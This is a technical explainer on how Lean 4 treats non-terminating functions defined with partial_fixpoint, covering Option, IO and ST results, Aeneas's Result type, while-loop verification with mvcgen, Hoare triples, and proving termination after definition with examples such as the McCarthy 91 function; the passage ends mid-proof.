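Lean provides an order for `IO`, although `IO` has no obvious value to represent an endless program. The order exists for every result type `α`, even an empty one, and requires only that the error type has a value. Its least element must therefore be an error, because an empty result type has no values to use instead. Like `none`, an error skips the remaining steps, so bind is monotone.

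In the logic, a handler that catches every error also catches the error that stands for non-termination, so a handler that returns 1 after any error returns 1 even when the program inside it runs forever. The compiled program never reaches the handler in that case, just as `answer` never reaches `isNone`.

The monad `ST` provides mutable state without errors, so Lean cannot use an error as its least element. Lean instead uses an unspecified ordinary result and an unspecified state, and requires the result type to have at least one value. Bind passes an ordinary result to the next step instead of stopping as it would at an error, so the least element does not stay least after bind. `ST` therefore has only the weaker property `MonadTail`, which requires bind to be monotone in the next step but not in the computation before it. This is enough when the recursive call comes last.

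### Functions into plain types

A function that returns a plain `Nat` has no spare value for an endless call. The simplest example is a version of `spin` without the `Option`:

```lean
def loop (x : Nat) : Nat := loop (x + 1)
partial_fixpoint
```

According to The Lean Language Reference, the bottom element of the flat order for such a type is a witness `w`, the value Lean uses to show that the function's type is inhabited. For `loop`, the approximations start at `w` and never change, so the logical function returns `w` on every input.

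The manual doesn't specify which number `w` is, so a proof shouldn't assume that it is 0, the default value of `Nat`. Dorais found that Lean's definition of `find` uses `Classical.choice`, an axiom that supplies an element of a non-empty type without identifying it. `w` may not come from this axiom, since taking the least upper bound of a chain also uses choice. For `ST`, Lean's definition explicitly takes the least element from choice.

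Even if we knew the witness `w`, we might not be able to tell from the value of `f x` whether the call had returned. If `w` were 0, `f x = 0` could mean that the program returned 0 or ran forever. The premise of a partial correctness theorem, `f x = some r`, has no counterpart here, because for every input there is an `r` with `f x = r`, whether or not the program terminates.

As a result, theorems about plain functions that never terminate are more often false or unprovable than vacuously true. The claim that every result of `spin` is the square of its input is vacuously true, because `spin` has no results. The corresponding claim about `loop` is that `loop x = x * x` for every `x`. Lean can disprove this because the unfolding equation makes `loop 0` equal to `loop 1`, but the claim implies that `loop 0` is 0 and `loop 1` is 1.

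A theorem about a search that may fail has to include the missing assumption. For example, Dorais's theorem about `find` assumes that some number from the starting point onwards satisfies `p`. The search also stops under this condition, and anyone who uses the theorem has to prove that the condition holds.

A programmer can also describe the terminating inputs separately and use that description in place of the missing premise that the call returns. In the thread that Protzenko started, Robin Arnez did this for a version of `myFn` that returns a plain integer. He defined a predicate `myFn.dom a b` that holds if `a` is 0, and otherwise holds if it holds for the arguments of the recursive call. He then proved that `b ≤ myFn a b` whenever `myFn.dom a b` holds, and that the predicate holds whenever `a` is twice a natural number.

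An unknown witness also prevents some accidental proofs. Suppose the `sort` function that returns only on sorted lists had a plain list as its result type, and its witness were known to be `[]`. Since `[]` is in order, one could prove in Lean that the output of `sort` is always in order, even on `[2, 1]`, where the program runs forever. The output would still not be a permutation of the input, since `[]` is not a permutation of `[2, 1]`. If the witness is unknown, one can't even prove that the output is in order for `[2, 1]`.

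But plain types don't prevent callers from hanging. Dorais gave a striking example, shown here in slightly rearranged form. The function `test` uses `find` to decide whether any number satisfies `p`, and `minValue` uses both to find the smallest value of `f`:

```lean
def test (p : Nat → Bool) : Bool := p (find 0 p)

def minValue (f : Nat → Nat) : Nat :=
  let isMin (i : Nat) : Bool := !(test (fun j => decide (f j < f i)))
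  f (find 0 isMin)
```

The outer search looks for an `i` at which no `j` gives a smaller value. In the logic, `test` always gives the right answer and the outer search always succeeds. Dorais says it isn't difficult to prove that `minValue (fun _ => 0)` is 0.

The compiled program never halts, whatever `f` is. For each `i`, `test` searches for a `j` with `f j < f i`. If it finds one, the outer search moves on to the next `i`. Once the outer search reaches an `i` that minimizes `f`, which is the right number, no such `j` exists and the inner search runs forever.

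### Result types that carry the specification

Lean programmers can put a specification into the result type. The subtype `{r : Nat // r % 2 = 0}` contains natural numbers, each paired with a proof that it is even. A terminating function with this result type is guaranteed to return an even number.

With `partial_fixpoint`, the same type guarantees much less:

```lean
instance : Inhabited {r : Nat // r % 2 = 0} := ⟨⟨0, rfl⟩⟩

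def loopEven (x : Nat) : {r : Nat // r % 2 = 0} :=
  loopEven (x + 1)
partial_fixpoint

example (x : Nat) : (loopEven x).val % 2 = 0 :=
  (loopEven x).property
```

The last statement doesn't assume that the call returns, so it isn't vacuously true. It is true because every value of the subtype is even, including the witness that stands for the non-terminating call. The compiled program never returns a value.

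The `instance` line shows that the subtype has a value, which Lean requires. This requirement rules out specifications that no result can meet. A function that takes `n` and returns `{r : Nat // r < n}` would need a natural number below 0 when `n` is 0, so Lean can't find a witness and rejects the definition. The same restriction stopped Dorais from proving a theorem with `partial_fixpoint`.

If some result does meet the specification, the requirement doesn't rule out an endless program. For example, a sorting function's result type for an input `xs` could contain only sorted permutations of `xs`. The programmer then has to show that every list has a sorted permutation, for instance by writing a working sorting function and using it in the instance. Lean would then accept a function with this result type that calls itself forever on the same list, and the compiled program would never use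 the working function from the instance.

A reader therefore can't tell from the result type alone whether the program returns a correct result or never returns, and has to check how Lean justified the recursion. Returning an `Option` of the subtype makes this uncertainty explicit in the type, because the proof of evenness comes only with a `some` result.

### Aeneas and its Result type

Aeneas translates Rust programs into Lean functions so that people can prove things about them. A Rust function can return normally, run forever, or panic, which means that it stops with an error, for example after reading past the end of an array. Son Ho posted Aeneas's type for these outcomes in Protzenko's thread in July 2025:

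```lean
inductive Result a where
  | ok (x : a)
  | fail
  | div
```

In `Result`, `ok` holds a normal result, `fail` stands for a panic, and `div` (short for "diverge") stands for a call that never returns. The order on `Result` is flat, with `div` at the bottom. Unlike `none` in `Option`, `div` stands only for non-termination in the translated program.

Ho wanted a partial correctness theorem for the `ok` and `fail` cases, but Lean generates one only for `Option`. Breitner suggested defining `Result a` as `Option (a + Unit)`, where `a + Unit` holds either a normal result or a marker for failure, and giving it the order of `Option`. Ho replied that this didn't work. He first blamed the order, but after a question from Aaron Liu he said the problem was bind. A `fail` has to stop the whole computation, but the ordinary bind of `Option` would pass the failure marker on to the next step.

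Ho instead derived the theorem from `fixpoint_induct`, which requires an admissible motive. He first proved that, for any result `r` and proposition `P`, "if `x` equals `r` and `r` isn't `div`, then `P` holds" is an admissible property of `x`. As with `Option`, the order is flat, so it is enough to check the least element, `div`. The property holds when `x` is `div`, because if `x` equals `r`, then `r` is `div` too and the second premise is false.

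He then applied this to `flipCoin'`, a version of `flipCoin` that returns `.ok i` instead of `some i`. With some names changed, the statement is:

```lean
theorem flipCoin'.partial_correctness (tape : Nat → Bool)
    (motive : Nat → Result Nat → Prop)
    (h : ∀ f : Nat → Result Nat,
      (∀ i r, f i = r → r ≠ .div → motive i r) →
      ∀ i r, (if tape i then .ok i else f (i + 2)) = r →
        r ≠ .div → motive i r)
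    (i : Nat) (r : Result Nat) :
    flipCoin' tape i = r → r ≠ .div → motive i r
```

The motive takes a whole `Result`, not just a number, so it can rule out panics. For `flipCoin'`, a suitable motive requires `r` to be `.ok n` for some `n` with `tape n` true. The theorem then shows that the program never panics or returns a wrong position, but it may still run forever. Ho planned to write an attribute that would generate such theorems for functions that return a `Result`.

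Specifications for these functions can differ in how much they demand:

| Specification for `flipCoin' tape i` | Allows a panic | Allows an endless run |
|---|---|---|
| If the result is `ok n`, then `tape n` is true | Yes | Yes |
| If the result isn't `div`, it is `ok n` with `tape n` true | No | Yes |
| The result is `ok n` for some `n` with `tape n` true | No | No |

Only the last specification requires the result to be `ok`, so it is a total correctness specification. It is false for a tape with no `true` at the positions the program visits. Ho's derived theorem can prove the other two specifications but not this one. Protzenko had asked for a way to reason about the terminating case without proving anything about the divergent one, so he and his colleagues wanted at least some specifications that permit `div`. Readers of a theorem about an Aeneas translation should therefore check whether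 it states that the result is `ok` or assumes that the result isn't `div`.

With Aeneas, people run the original Rust program, not code that Lean compiles from the translation. Rust has no expression that tests whether a call will return, so a Rust program can't contain a test like the one in `answer`. Someone who writes Lean functions around the translated ones can still match on `div` and prove facts about a result that no running program could produce.

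## How do while loops and Hoare triples in Lean treat non-termination?

Lean users have been able to prove properties of `while` loops since June 2026, but the rules Lean supplies for them require a proof that the loop ends. Specifications of `Option`-valued functions instead treat a call that never ends like an exception, and the person writing the specification decides whether to allow exceptions.

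### Triples, invariants and measures

In Lean, the Hoare triple `⦃P⦄ prog ⦃Q⦄` means that if the precondition `P` holds before the program `prog` runs, the postcondition `Q` holds afterwards. Lean's *Verifying Imperative Programs Using mvcgen* defines the triple to hold if `P` implies the weakest precondition of `prog` and `Q`, which is the least demanding condition that guarantees `Q` after `prog` runs.

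The tactic `mvcgen` breaks a triple into smaller statements, called verification conditions. The user supplies an invariant for each loop, which is a statement that is true when the loop starts and that every pass preserves, so it is still true when the loop ends. The tutorial's first example sums an array with a `for` loop and a variable `out`, using the invariant that `out` equals the sum of the elements visited so far. When the loop ends, it has visited every element, so `out` is the sum of the array.

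A `for` loop over an array stops after visiting each element at most once, but a `while` loop has no such limit. Proving that a `while` loop stops requires a termination measure, as in well-founded recursion. Here the measure is a natural number, computed from the loop's variables, that decreases on every pass.

### How while loops became verifiable

Lean translates `while` and `repeat` loops into calls to a function named `Lean.Loop.forIn`. Lean's developers originally defined this function with `partial`, so proofs could not use its definition. *open `Lean.Loop` / `repeat` and `while` notation to proofs* (Arnez, February 2025) proposed replacing it with a version that satisfies an unfolding equation. The proof of concept used `partial_fixpoint` and covered most monads.

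In July 2025, Lebrón (2025) tried `mvcgen` on a `while` loop that searches a list and was left with a goal about `Lean.Loop`. That November, Bentkamp (2025) asked in *Verifying while loops (with mvcgen)* whether anyone was working on the problem and suggested a second definition based on `partial_fixpoint`. Paul Reichert described two other plans: a `while ... decreasing` syntax with the termination proof written next to the loop, and a way to supply the proof later, although users would still need it before they could prove anything about the loop. Sebastian Graf thought the second quarter of 2026 was a realistic date.

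Lean 4.31.0, released on 13 June 2026, introduced verifiable loops. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.31.0 (2026-06-13)* (2026), existing loops need no source changes and now expand to a new function, `whileM`, which has a provable unfolding equation. Lean's later *Init.While* documentation calls this function `repeatM`.

`repeatM` takes a function `f` that performs one pass of the loop. `f` returns either `.inl a'`, to continue with the new state `a'`, or `.inr b`, to finish with the result `b`. In Hoare's division program, for example, the state is the pair of `r` and `q`. The equation amounts to:

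```lean
repeatM f a = do
  match ← f a with
  | .inl a' => repeatM f a'
  | .inr b => pure b
```

The equation holds for endless loops too. Its proof, in Lean's *Init.Internal.Order.While*, uses `fix` to construct a least fixpoint. But the resulting lemma states only the equation, so, as with `spin`, it can't by itself prove that an endless loop in `Option` has the value `none`.

### Why MonadTail is enough for loops

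The unfolding lemma holds for any monad `m` with a `MonadTail` instance. The class requires a chain-complete partial order on `m β` for every nonempty type `β`. It also requires bind to be monotone in its second argument, the function that runs the next step, whereas `MonoBind` requires monotonicity in both arguments.

The weaker condition is enough because of where a loop calls itself. Suppose `g ⊑ h`, where `g` and `h` are two candidates for the whole loop. One step of the construction gives

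```lean
f a >>= fun | .inl a' => g a' | .inr b => pure b
f a >>= fun | .inl a' => h a' | .inr b => pure b
```

The first argument of bind is `f a` in both lines, because a single pass doesn't call the loop. The second arguments differ only where the loop continues, and there `g a' ⊑ h a'`. Since bind is monotone in its second argument, the first line is `⊑` the second. The functional is therefore monotone, so it has a least fixpoint.

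Breitner's `f91` doesn't have this shape. Its inner recursive call is the first argument of a bind, so replacing `g` by `h` changes both sides of the bind, and `MonadTail` provides no way to compare the results. `Tree.rev` has the same problem because it makes further recursive calls after the first one returns. Nested loops don't, because the inner loop doesn't call the outer one.

The weaker condition makes loops available in more monads. Lean has `MonadTail` instances for `Option`, `IO` and `ST`, among others, although `ST` doesn't satisfy the stronger condition. A `while` loop automatically meets the requirement that `β` has a value, because its starting state has the type that the loop returns.

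### The measure in Lean's loop rules

The unfolding equation lets a user reason about a loop one pass at a time. For whole loops, Lean's *Std.Internal.Do.Triple.SpecLemmas* has two rules, `Spec.repeatM` and `Spec.forIn_loop`, which both take a measure and an invariant. The invariant has one part for a loop that is still running and another for one that has finished. For an ordinary `while` loop, a helper function builds both parts from a single invariant and a condition that holds on exit, usually the negation of the loop's condition.

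The user then has to prove a triple for a single pass:

- Before the pass, the invariant for a running loop holds.
- If the pass continues, the new state has a smaller measure and satisfies the invariant.
- If the pass finishes, the result satisfies the exit part of the invariant.

The rules also take an exception postcondition, which must hold if the pass throws an exception. Setting it to `True` permits exceptions, but the rules still require a measure. Lean lists no version without a measure alongside these two rules.

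A version for all monads would be unsound. One counterexample is `Id`, the monad of plain values. It satisfies the conditions of `MonadTail`, because any type with a value can be given a flat order and bind in `Id` just applies a function. If a loop in `Id` continues on every pass, then every pass preserves an invariant that is `True` while the loop runs and `False` on exit, because no pass exits. Without a measure, the rule would imply that the loop's result satisfies `False`. Every computation in `Id` has a value in the logic, even an endless one, so this would prove `False`.

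In `Option`, a rule without a measure is sound if its conclusion covers only loops that return. Anyone can prove one by writing the loop with `partial_fixpoint`:

```lean
def repeatOpt {α β : Type} (f : α → Option (α ⊕ β)) (a : α) :
    Option β := do
  match ← f a with
  | .inl a' => repeatOpt f a'
  | .inr b => return b
partial_fixpoint

theorem repeatOpt_partial {α β : Type} (f : α → Option (α ⊕ β))
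    (inv : α → Prop) (post : β → Prop)
    (continues : ∀ a a', inv a → f a = some (.inl a') → inv a')
    (finishes : ∀ a b, inv a → f a = some (.inr b) → post b)
    (a : α) (b : β) : repeatOpt f a = some b → inv a → post b := by
  apply repeatOpt.partial_correctness
    (motive := fun a b => inv a → post b)
  intro g ih a b h ha
  cases hf : f a with
  | none => simp [hf] at h
  | some r =>
    cases r with
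    | inl a' =>
      simp [hf] at h
      exact ih a' b h (continues a a' ha hf)
    | inr b' =>
      simp [hf] at h
      subst h
      exact finishes a b' ha hf
```

The premise `continues` covers passes that continue, and `finishes` covers the last one. The motive is that if the invariant holds at the start, the result satisfies `post`. The proof relies on `repeatOpt` being the least solution of its equation. The published unfolding lemma for `repeatM` doesn't establish this, so the proof doesn't carry over directly to ordinary `while` loops.

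Lean's measure also depends only on the loop's own variables, which rules out some simple loops:

```lean
def drain : StateM Nat Unit := do
  while (← get) > 0 do
    modify (· - 1)
```

This loop lowers a counter to 0, but the counter is in the monad's state and the loop has no variables of its own, so a measure has the same value before and after every pass. The programmer can copy the counter into a local variable and use that as the measure, with an invariant stating that the two are equal. They can also use the unfolding equation and ordinary induction on the counter.

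A `for` loop over an iterator may also never terminate, because an iterator produces elements one at a time and may never run out. Lean's loop rules for iterators require the iterator's type to have an instance of the `Finite` class, so they apply only to iterators that eventually run out.

### Deferring the termination proof

Lean now has a function for the other plan that Reichert described, supplying a termination proof after the definition. The function, `WellFounded.extrinsicFix`, is in *Init.WFExtrinsicFix*. It takes a relation `R` and a function body in which every recursive call comes with a proof that `R` relates the new argument to the old one. If the user later proves that `R` is well-founded, meaning that it has no infinite descent, a theorem gives the recursive equation. Until then the function is opaque, as it would be with `partial`.

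The programmer can choose `R` to describe exactly the calls that the program makes, which leaves termination as the only thing to prove. A variant, `partialExtrinsicFix`, allows this proof to cover one input at a time:

```lean
def half (a : Int) : Int :=
  WellFounded.partialExtrinsicFix (C := fun _ => Int)
    (fun a' a => a ≠ 0 ∧ a' = a - 2)
    (fun a again =>
      if h : a ≠ 0 then again (a - 2) ⟨h, rfl⟩ + 1 else 0) a
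```

The parameter `again` stands for the recursive call. Like `myFn`, the function runs forever if `a` is odd or negative. Those inputs keep `R` from being well-founded, so `extrinsicFix` would never supply the equation. `partialExtrinsicFix` only requires `Acc R a`, which rules out infinite descent from `a`. For 6, the calls go to 4, 2 and 0 and then stop. The user can therefore prove `Acc R 6` and obtain `half 6 = half 4 + 1`, and three more steps give `half 6 = 3`.

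No such proof exists for 5, so even `half 5 = half 3 + 1` is unprovable. With `partial_fixpoint`, the corresponding equation for `myFn` holds on every input. The induction theorem `partial_correctness` also has no counterpart here, so users can't prove partial correctness on inputs for which termination is unknown. This restriction prevents a theorem from holding only because the program never returns, but it also rules out useful results about functions like `stoppingTime`, which follows the Collatz rule.

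In exchange, `extrinsicFix` accepts bodies that `partial_fixpoint` rejects. For example, `half` returns a plain integer and adds 1 to the result of its recursive call, so it isn't tail-recursive. `extrinsicFix` also has no monotonicity check, so the body can match freely on recursive results.

### How a triple classifies none

A program that throws an exception returns no result, so a postcondition about the result doesn't determine whether the program meets its specification. `Std.Do`, the library that `mvcgen` works on, splits a postcondition into one part for normal results and one for exceptions. In the common cases, `⇓ r => Q r` forbids exceptions and `⇓? r => Q r` allows them. The tutorial calls these the total and partial interpretations, by analogy with how older program logics treat non-termination.

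In `Option`, the exception is `none`. Lean applies the normal part of the postcondition to the value inside a `some`, and the exception part to `none`. A newer version of the library, which Lean's *Std.Internal.Do.WP.Basic* documents, passes the two parts as separate arguments, `post` and `epost`. For `Option` the definition comes down to:

```lean
def wp {α : Type} (x : Option α) (post : α → Prop) (epost : Prop) :
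    Prop :=
  match x with
  | some a => post a
  | none => epost

theorem wp_allow {α : Type} (x : Option α) (Q : α → Prop) :
    wp x Q True ↔ ∀ r, x = some r → Q r := by
  cases x <;> simp [wp]

theorem wp_forbid {α : Type} (x : Option α) (Q : α → Prop) :
    wp x Q False ↔ ∃ r, x = some r ∧ Q r := by
  cases x <;> simp [wp]
```

The right-hand sides are partial and total correctness for a single call. The triples match them exactly because they treat `none`, the result of a call that never terminates, as an exception. So `spin n` satisfies every postcondition with `⇓?`, but with `⇓` it satisfies none unless the precondition is false.

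The exception part can also be a condition between `True` and `False`. In the tutorial's example, a supply of fresh numbers with an upper limit throws an exception only if it has run out. The linked-list function `search` returns `none` both at the end of a list and on an endless cycle. A suitable exception part for it is "no node reachable from the start passes the test". This is true in both cases, so the triple holds even if the program hangs on a cycle.

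The same notation gives a different guarantee for Aeneas programs. The tutorial shows how to connect their `Result` type to `mvcgen`, treating `fail` (a panic) as an exception and giving `div` (non-termination) the weakest precondition `False`, whatever the postcondition. The table assumes a true precondition.

| Value of the call | Satisfies `⇓ r => Q r` | Satisfies `⇓? r => Q r` |
|---|---|---|
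| `some r` or `ok r` | If `Q r` | If `Q r` |
| `none`, after a deliberate failure | No | Yes |
| `none`, for an endless run | No | Yes |
| `fail e` | No | Yes |
| `div` | No | No |

The meaning of `⇓?` therefore depends on the monad. In `Option` it permits endless runs, but with the tutorial's definition for `Result` it permits only panics. If that definition used `True` instead of `False` for `div`, `⇓?` would permit endless runs as well. The tutorial's closing lemma, which turns a weakest precondition into a fact about the program, would then need an extra case for `div`, which it can currently ignore because nothing satisfies `False`.

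Velvet, a program verifier built inside Lean, lets users choose between partial and total correctness modes. It is built on Loom, whose weakest preconditions have the same form as those in Lean's newer library, with one postcondition for normal results and another for exceptions. Verifying a loop requires an invariant in both modes, and total mode also requires a measure. Lean's own rules for `while` loops correspond to total mode, and proving partial correctness requires `partial_fixpoint` and a theorem like `repeatOpt_partial`.

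### Contracts in the function's header

Programmers can also write a specification as part of the function definition. Lean 4.34.0, released on 14 September 2026, has a `requires` clause for the precondition and an `ensures` clause for the postcondition. A tactic called `vcgen` then tries to prove that the function meets them, and a block at the end of the definition can hold proofs of whatever `vcgen` leaves open. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026) gives this example of a postcondition with a separate case for each form of the result:

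```lean
ensures
  | none => False
  | some v => 2 * v ≤ n
```

The first case forbids `none`, so the function must return some `v` with `2 * v ≤ n`. Changing `False` to `True` would allow `none` and constrain only the numbers the function returns. If `none` also stands for a call that never ends, as it does for functions defined with `partial_fixpoint`, then `False` requires total correctness and `True` requires only partial correctness.

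The meaning of `none` depends on the function's type here too. In a function of type `Id (Option Nat)`, `none` is an ordinary result inside the monad `Id`, and the logical value of an endless loop could be `none` or `some n` for any number `n`. So the clause `none => False` doesn't rule out an endless run in such a function, but the rule for `while` loops does because it requires a measure.

Contracts can include invariants for `for` loops, written next to the loop. The release notes describe this for lists, hash maps, ranges and other containers. These annotations have no effect at run time, so they won't interrupt a program that hangs. Lean's *Std.Internal.Do.Gadget.ForIn* confirms that loop invariants have no runtime effect. The syntax is still experimental, and Lean warns users unless they set an option. The developers plan a major release of `vcgen` for version 4.35.0.

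### Verifying division with and without a measure

Hoare's division program shows what the measure adds. As a `while` loop, it is:

```lean
def quotRem (x y : Nat) : Option (Nat × Nat) := do
  let mut r := x
  let mut q := 0
  while y ≤ r do
    r := r - y
    q := q + 1
  return (q, r)
```

For total correctness, the specification forbids `none` and requires `x = r + y * q` and `r < y` at the end. Lean's rule requires a measure, naturally `r`, and an invariant, `x = r + y * q`. The loop exits when `r < y`. The proof also assumes `0 < y`. The tutorial recommends making such a condition an ordinary hypothesis of the theorem when it doesn't involve the monad's state.

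At the start, `r` is `x` and `q` is 0, so the invariant holds. On exit, the loop's condition `y ≤ r` is false, which gives `r < y`. The body never returns `none`, so the exception part holds too. The remaining work is a pass that continues:

```lean
example (x y r q : Nat) (hy : 0 < y) (hinv : x = r + y * q)
    (h : y ≤ r) :
    r - y < r ∧ x = (r - y) + y * (q + 1) := by
  have hq : y * (q + 1) = y * q + y := Nat.mul_succ y q
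  omega
```

The first half of the conclusion is that the measure decreases, and the second is that the invariant holds for the new values. Only the first half uses `hy`. If `y` were 0, the first half would require `r < r`, and no other measure would work because the loop would run forever.

For partial correctness, the recursive version `divide` from earlier is more convenient, since Lean generates `partial_correctness` for it:

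```lean
theorem divide_spec (y r q : Nat) (s : Nat × Nat) :
    divide y r q = some s →
      s.2 + y * s.1 = r + y * q ∧ s.2 < y := by
  apply divide.partial_correctness y
    (fun r q s => s.2 + y * s.1 = r + y * q ∧ s.2 < y)
  intro f ih r q s h
  split at h
  · next hy =>
    have hs := ih _ _ _ h
    have hq : y * (q + 1) = y * q + y := Nat.mul_succ y q
    omega
  · next hy =>
    cases h
    exact ⟨rfl, Nat.not_le.mp hy⟩
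```

Here `s.1` is the quotient and `s.2` is the remainder. Starting with `r = x` and `q = 0` gives Hoare's specification. In the first branch, the assumption about the recursive call and the same fact about multiplication preserve the equation. In the second branch, the program returns its current values, and `r < y` holds because the test failed.

This proof uses no measure and does not assume `0 < y`. A caller who relies on the total version must prove that the divisor is positive, but then knows that the division will terminate.

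## How is termination proved after the function has been defined?

To prove that an `Option`-valued function terminates on an input, one proves that it returns a `some` there. Lean has already accepted the function, so this is an ordinary theorem whose proof can use the unfolding equation and anything proved with `partial_correctness`. If the return type is plain, the value doesn't show whether the function terminates, so people instead define a predicate for the inputs on which it does.

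### The two forms of the claim

For a function `f` into `Option`, the usual targets are:

```lean
(f x).isSome                    -- f returns a result on x
∃ r, f x = some r ∧ Q x r       -- and the result satisfies Q
```

The second is total correctness for a single input. It follows from the first and a partial correctness theorem:

```lean
theorem total_of_partial {α β : Type} {f : α → Option β}
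    {Q : α → β → Prop} (hpart : ∀ x r, f x = some r → Q x r)
    (x : α) (hterm : (f x).isSome) : ∃ r, f x = some r ∧ Q x r := by
  obtain ⟨r, hr⟩ := Option.isSome_iff_exists.mp hterm
  exact ⟨r, hr, hpart x r hr⟩
```

So a partial correctness proof is never wasted work, because a later termination proof turns it into a total one.

`isSome` is too strong a target for a function that can return `none` as a normal result. The linked-list function `search` returns `none` when it reaches the end of a list, so `isSome` is false even though the program terminates. As we saw with `stuck`, a `some` value also doesn't guarantee that the compiled program returns unless the other functions it calls return.

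### McCarthy 91 and its measure

On the input 95, the McCarthy function first computes `f91 106`, which is 96, and then `f91 96`, so the measure `101 - n` falls from 6 to 5. The measure falls on every other input up to 100 as well, but Lean cannot use this fact while it is still processing the definition. In well-founded recursion, the function's body receives an unknown function for the recursive calls, and the termination proof can use only that function's type. For the outer call, the proof must therefore show `101 - m < 101 - n` for an arbitrary number `m`, which is false if `m` is 0.

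In *McCarthy 91 function using partial_fixpoint*, Breitner (2025) posted a solution on Zulip after Bhavik Mehta asked whether the new `partial_fixpoint` feature could help. In the replies, Markus Himmel pointed to a version that uses well-founded recursion with the result type `{m : Nat // m ≥ n - 10}`. This type guarantees that the inner call, on `n + 11`, returns at least `n + 1`, so the outer call lowers the measure. The termination proof is short, but the function's type contains a fact used only in this proof. Lean also timed out when Himmel asked for the function's induction theorem.

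Breitner's own definition, the `Option`-valued `f91` with `partial_fixpoint`, needs no such fact. Once Lean has accepted it, he proves what the function returns, separately for inputs above 100 and up to 100. Here are the two theorems, slightly rearranged and with the second one's measure written out:

```lean
theorem f91_spec_high : ∀ n : Nat, 100 < n → f91 n = some (n - 10) := by
  intro n h
  unfold f91
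  simp [h]

theorem f91_spec_low (n : Nat) (h : n ≤ 100) : f91 n = some 91 := by
  rw [f91, if_neg (by omega)]
  by_cases h90 : n < 90
  · rw [f91_spec_low (n + 11) (by omega)]
    exact f91_spec_low 91 (by omega)
  · rw [f91_spec_high (n + 11) (by omega),
      show n + 11 - 10 = n + 1 by omega]
    by_cases h100 : n = 100
    · subst h100
      exact f91_spec_high 101 (by omega)
    · exact f91_spec_low (n + 1) (by omega)
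termination_by 101 - n
```

Above 100, one unfolding gives the answer. Up to 100, the proof depends on what the inner call returns:

- If `n` is below 90, then `n + 11` is at most 100. The theorem for `n + 11` gives 91 as the result of the inner call, and the theorem for 91 gives the result of the outer one.
- If `n` is between 90 and 99, the inner call is above 100 and returns `n + 1`. The theorem for `n + 1` finishes the proof.
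- If `n` is 100, the inner call returns 101, and `f91 101` is 91 by the theorem for inputs above 100.

The proof of `f91_spec_low` applies the theorem recursively to the inputs `n + 11`, 91 and `n + 1`. Lean accepts a recursive proof only if the recursion terminates, so termination is now proved here instead of in the definition of `f91`, with the same measure that failed before. The measure works now because the proof first replaces `f91 (n + 11)` with its value, 91 or `n + 1`, so Lean only has to compare numbers that don't depend on an unknown result of `f91`. Breitner's original omits the last line, and Lean finds a measure by itself.

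The remaining steps are short:

```lean
theorem f91_total (n : Nat) : (f91 n).isSome := by
  by_cases h : n ≤ 100
  · simp [f91_spec_low n h]
  · simp [f91_spec_high n (by omega)]

def f91! (n : Nat) : Nat := (f91 n).get (f91_total n)
```

`Option.get` takes an optional value together with a proof that it is a `some`, and returns the value inside. The result is an ordinary function from `Nat` to `Nat`, so callers no longer have to deal with an `Option`. In the thread, Breitner also proved that `f91!` satisfies the equation that Lean had refused as a definition:

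```lean
f91! n = if n > 100 then n - 10 else f91! (f91! (n + 11))
```

His proof moves `get` inside the bind with a few general lemmas about `Option`, and does not use the fact that the answer is 91. The same steps should therefore work for other total functions, and he suggested that Lean might one day automate them.

### Proving termination from a bound on the result

`f91_spec_low` requires knowing the exact result in advance, but a realistic program may have no formula for its result, and a termination proof usually needs much less. In *Partial and Nested Recursive Function Definitions in Higher-Order Logic*, Krauss proves in Isabelle that McCarthy's function terminates, using only the bound `n < f91 n + 11`. He first proves the bound for inputs on which the function terminates, and then uses it to show that the outer call lowers the measure.

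The same plan works in Lean, with `partial_correctness` supplying the bound:

```lean
theorem f91_bound (n r : Nat) : f91 n = some r → n < r + 11 := by
  apply f91.partial_correctness (fun n r => n < r + 11)
  intro f ih n r h
  split at h
  · simp at h
    omega
  · cases hm : f (n + 11) with
    | none => simp [hm] at h
    | some m =>
      simp [hm] at h
      have h1 := ih _ _ hm
      have h2 := ih _ _ h
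      omega

theorem f91_returns (n : Nat) : (f91 n).isSome := by
  rw [f91]
  split
  · rfl
  · obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ :=
      Option.isSome_iff_exists.mp (f91_returns (n + 11))
    have hlt := f91_bound _ _ hm
    rw [hm]
    exact f91_returns m
termination_by 101 - n
```

In the second theorem, the recursive proof for `n + 11` shows that the inner call returns some `m`. For that call, `f91_bound` gives `n + 11 < m + 11`, so `m` is greater than `n` and the proof may continue with `m`. The argument doesn't involve the number 91, and it isn't circular, because the proof of `f91_bound` doesn't assume that any call returns.

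Krauss's larger example is unification, which looks for a substitution that makes two terms equal. To unify two compound terms, the algorithm unifies their first parts, applies the resulting substitution to the second parts, and then unifies those. Applying a substitution can make a term bigger, so the size of the terms is not a suitable measure. Krauss first proves that any substitution the algorithm returns is correct. He then proves that it introduces no new variables and that it either changes nothing or eliminates a variable. The measure is the number of variables in the two terms, with the size of the first term to break ties. All three results are partial correctness theorems, and total correctness follows once he uses the measure to prove termination.

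### A predicate for the inputs on which the program stops

`isSome` is not available for the version of `myFn` that returns a plain integer. Robin Arnez's predicate for its terminating inputs, from the thread that Protzenko started, has one constructor for each branch of the program. In slightly altered form:

```lean
def plainFn (a b : Int) : Int :=
  if a = 0 then b else plainFn (a - 2) (b + 1)
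partial_fixpoint

inductive Dom : Int → Int → Prop where
  | stop (a b : Int) : a = 0 → Dom a b
  | call (a b : Int) : a ≠ 0 → Dom (a - 2) (b + 1) → Dom a b
```

A proof of an inductive predicate is a finite construction. A proof of `Dom 6 0` contains a proof of `Dom 4 1`, which contains a proof of `Dom 2 2`, which contains a proof of `Dom 0 3`, which uses `stop`. Each layer corresponds to one call of the program. For the inputs 5 and 0, the layers would never end, so `Dom 5 0` has no proof.

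Induction on such a proof follows the calls of the program:

```lean
theorem le_plainFn {a b : Int} (h : Dom a b) : b ≤ plainFn a b := by
  induction h with
  | stop a b ha => simp [ha, plainFn]
  | call a b ha _ ih =>
    rw [plainFn, if_neg ha]
    omega
```

In the `call` case, the assumption `ih` is that `b + 1 ≤ plainFn (a - 2) (b + 1)`, and unfolding `plainFn a b` once completes the argument. A separate induction on `k` proves termination, meaning that `Dom (2 * k) b` holds for every natural number `k`. This induction works because `2 * (k + 1) - 2` is `2 * k`.

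Lean does not check that a handwritten predicate matches the program. Someone who left out the premise `Dom (a - 2) (b + 1)` could prove `Dom a b` for all integers, and the proof would say nothing about termination. For a function into `Option`, the match itself can be a theorem. `Dom` depends only on which calls the program makes, so it also fits the `Option` version of `myFn`:

```lean
theorem dom_iff (a b : Int) : Dom a b ↔ (myFn a b).isSome := by
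  constructor
  · intro h
    induction h with
    | stop a b ha => rw [myFn]; simp [ha]
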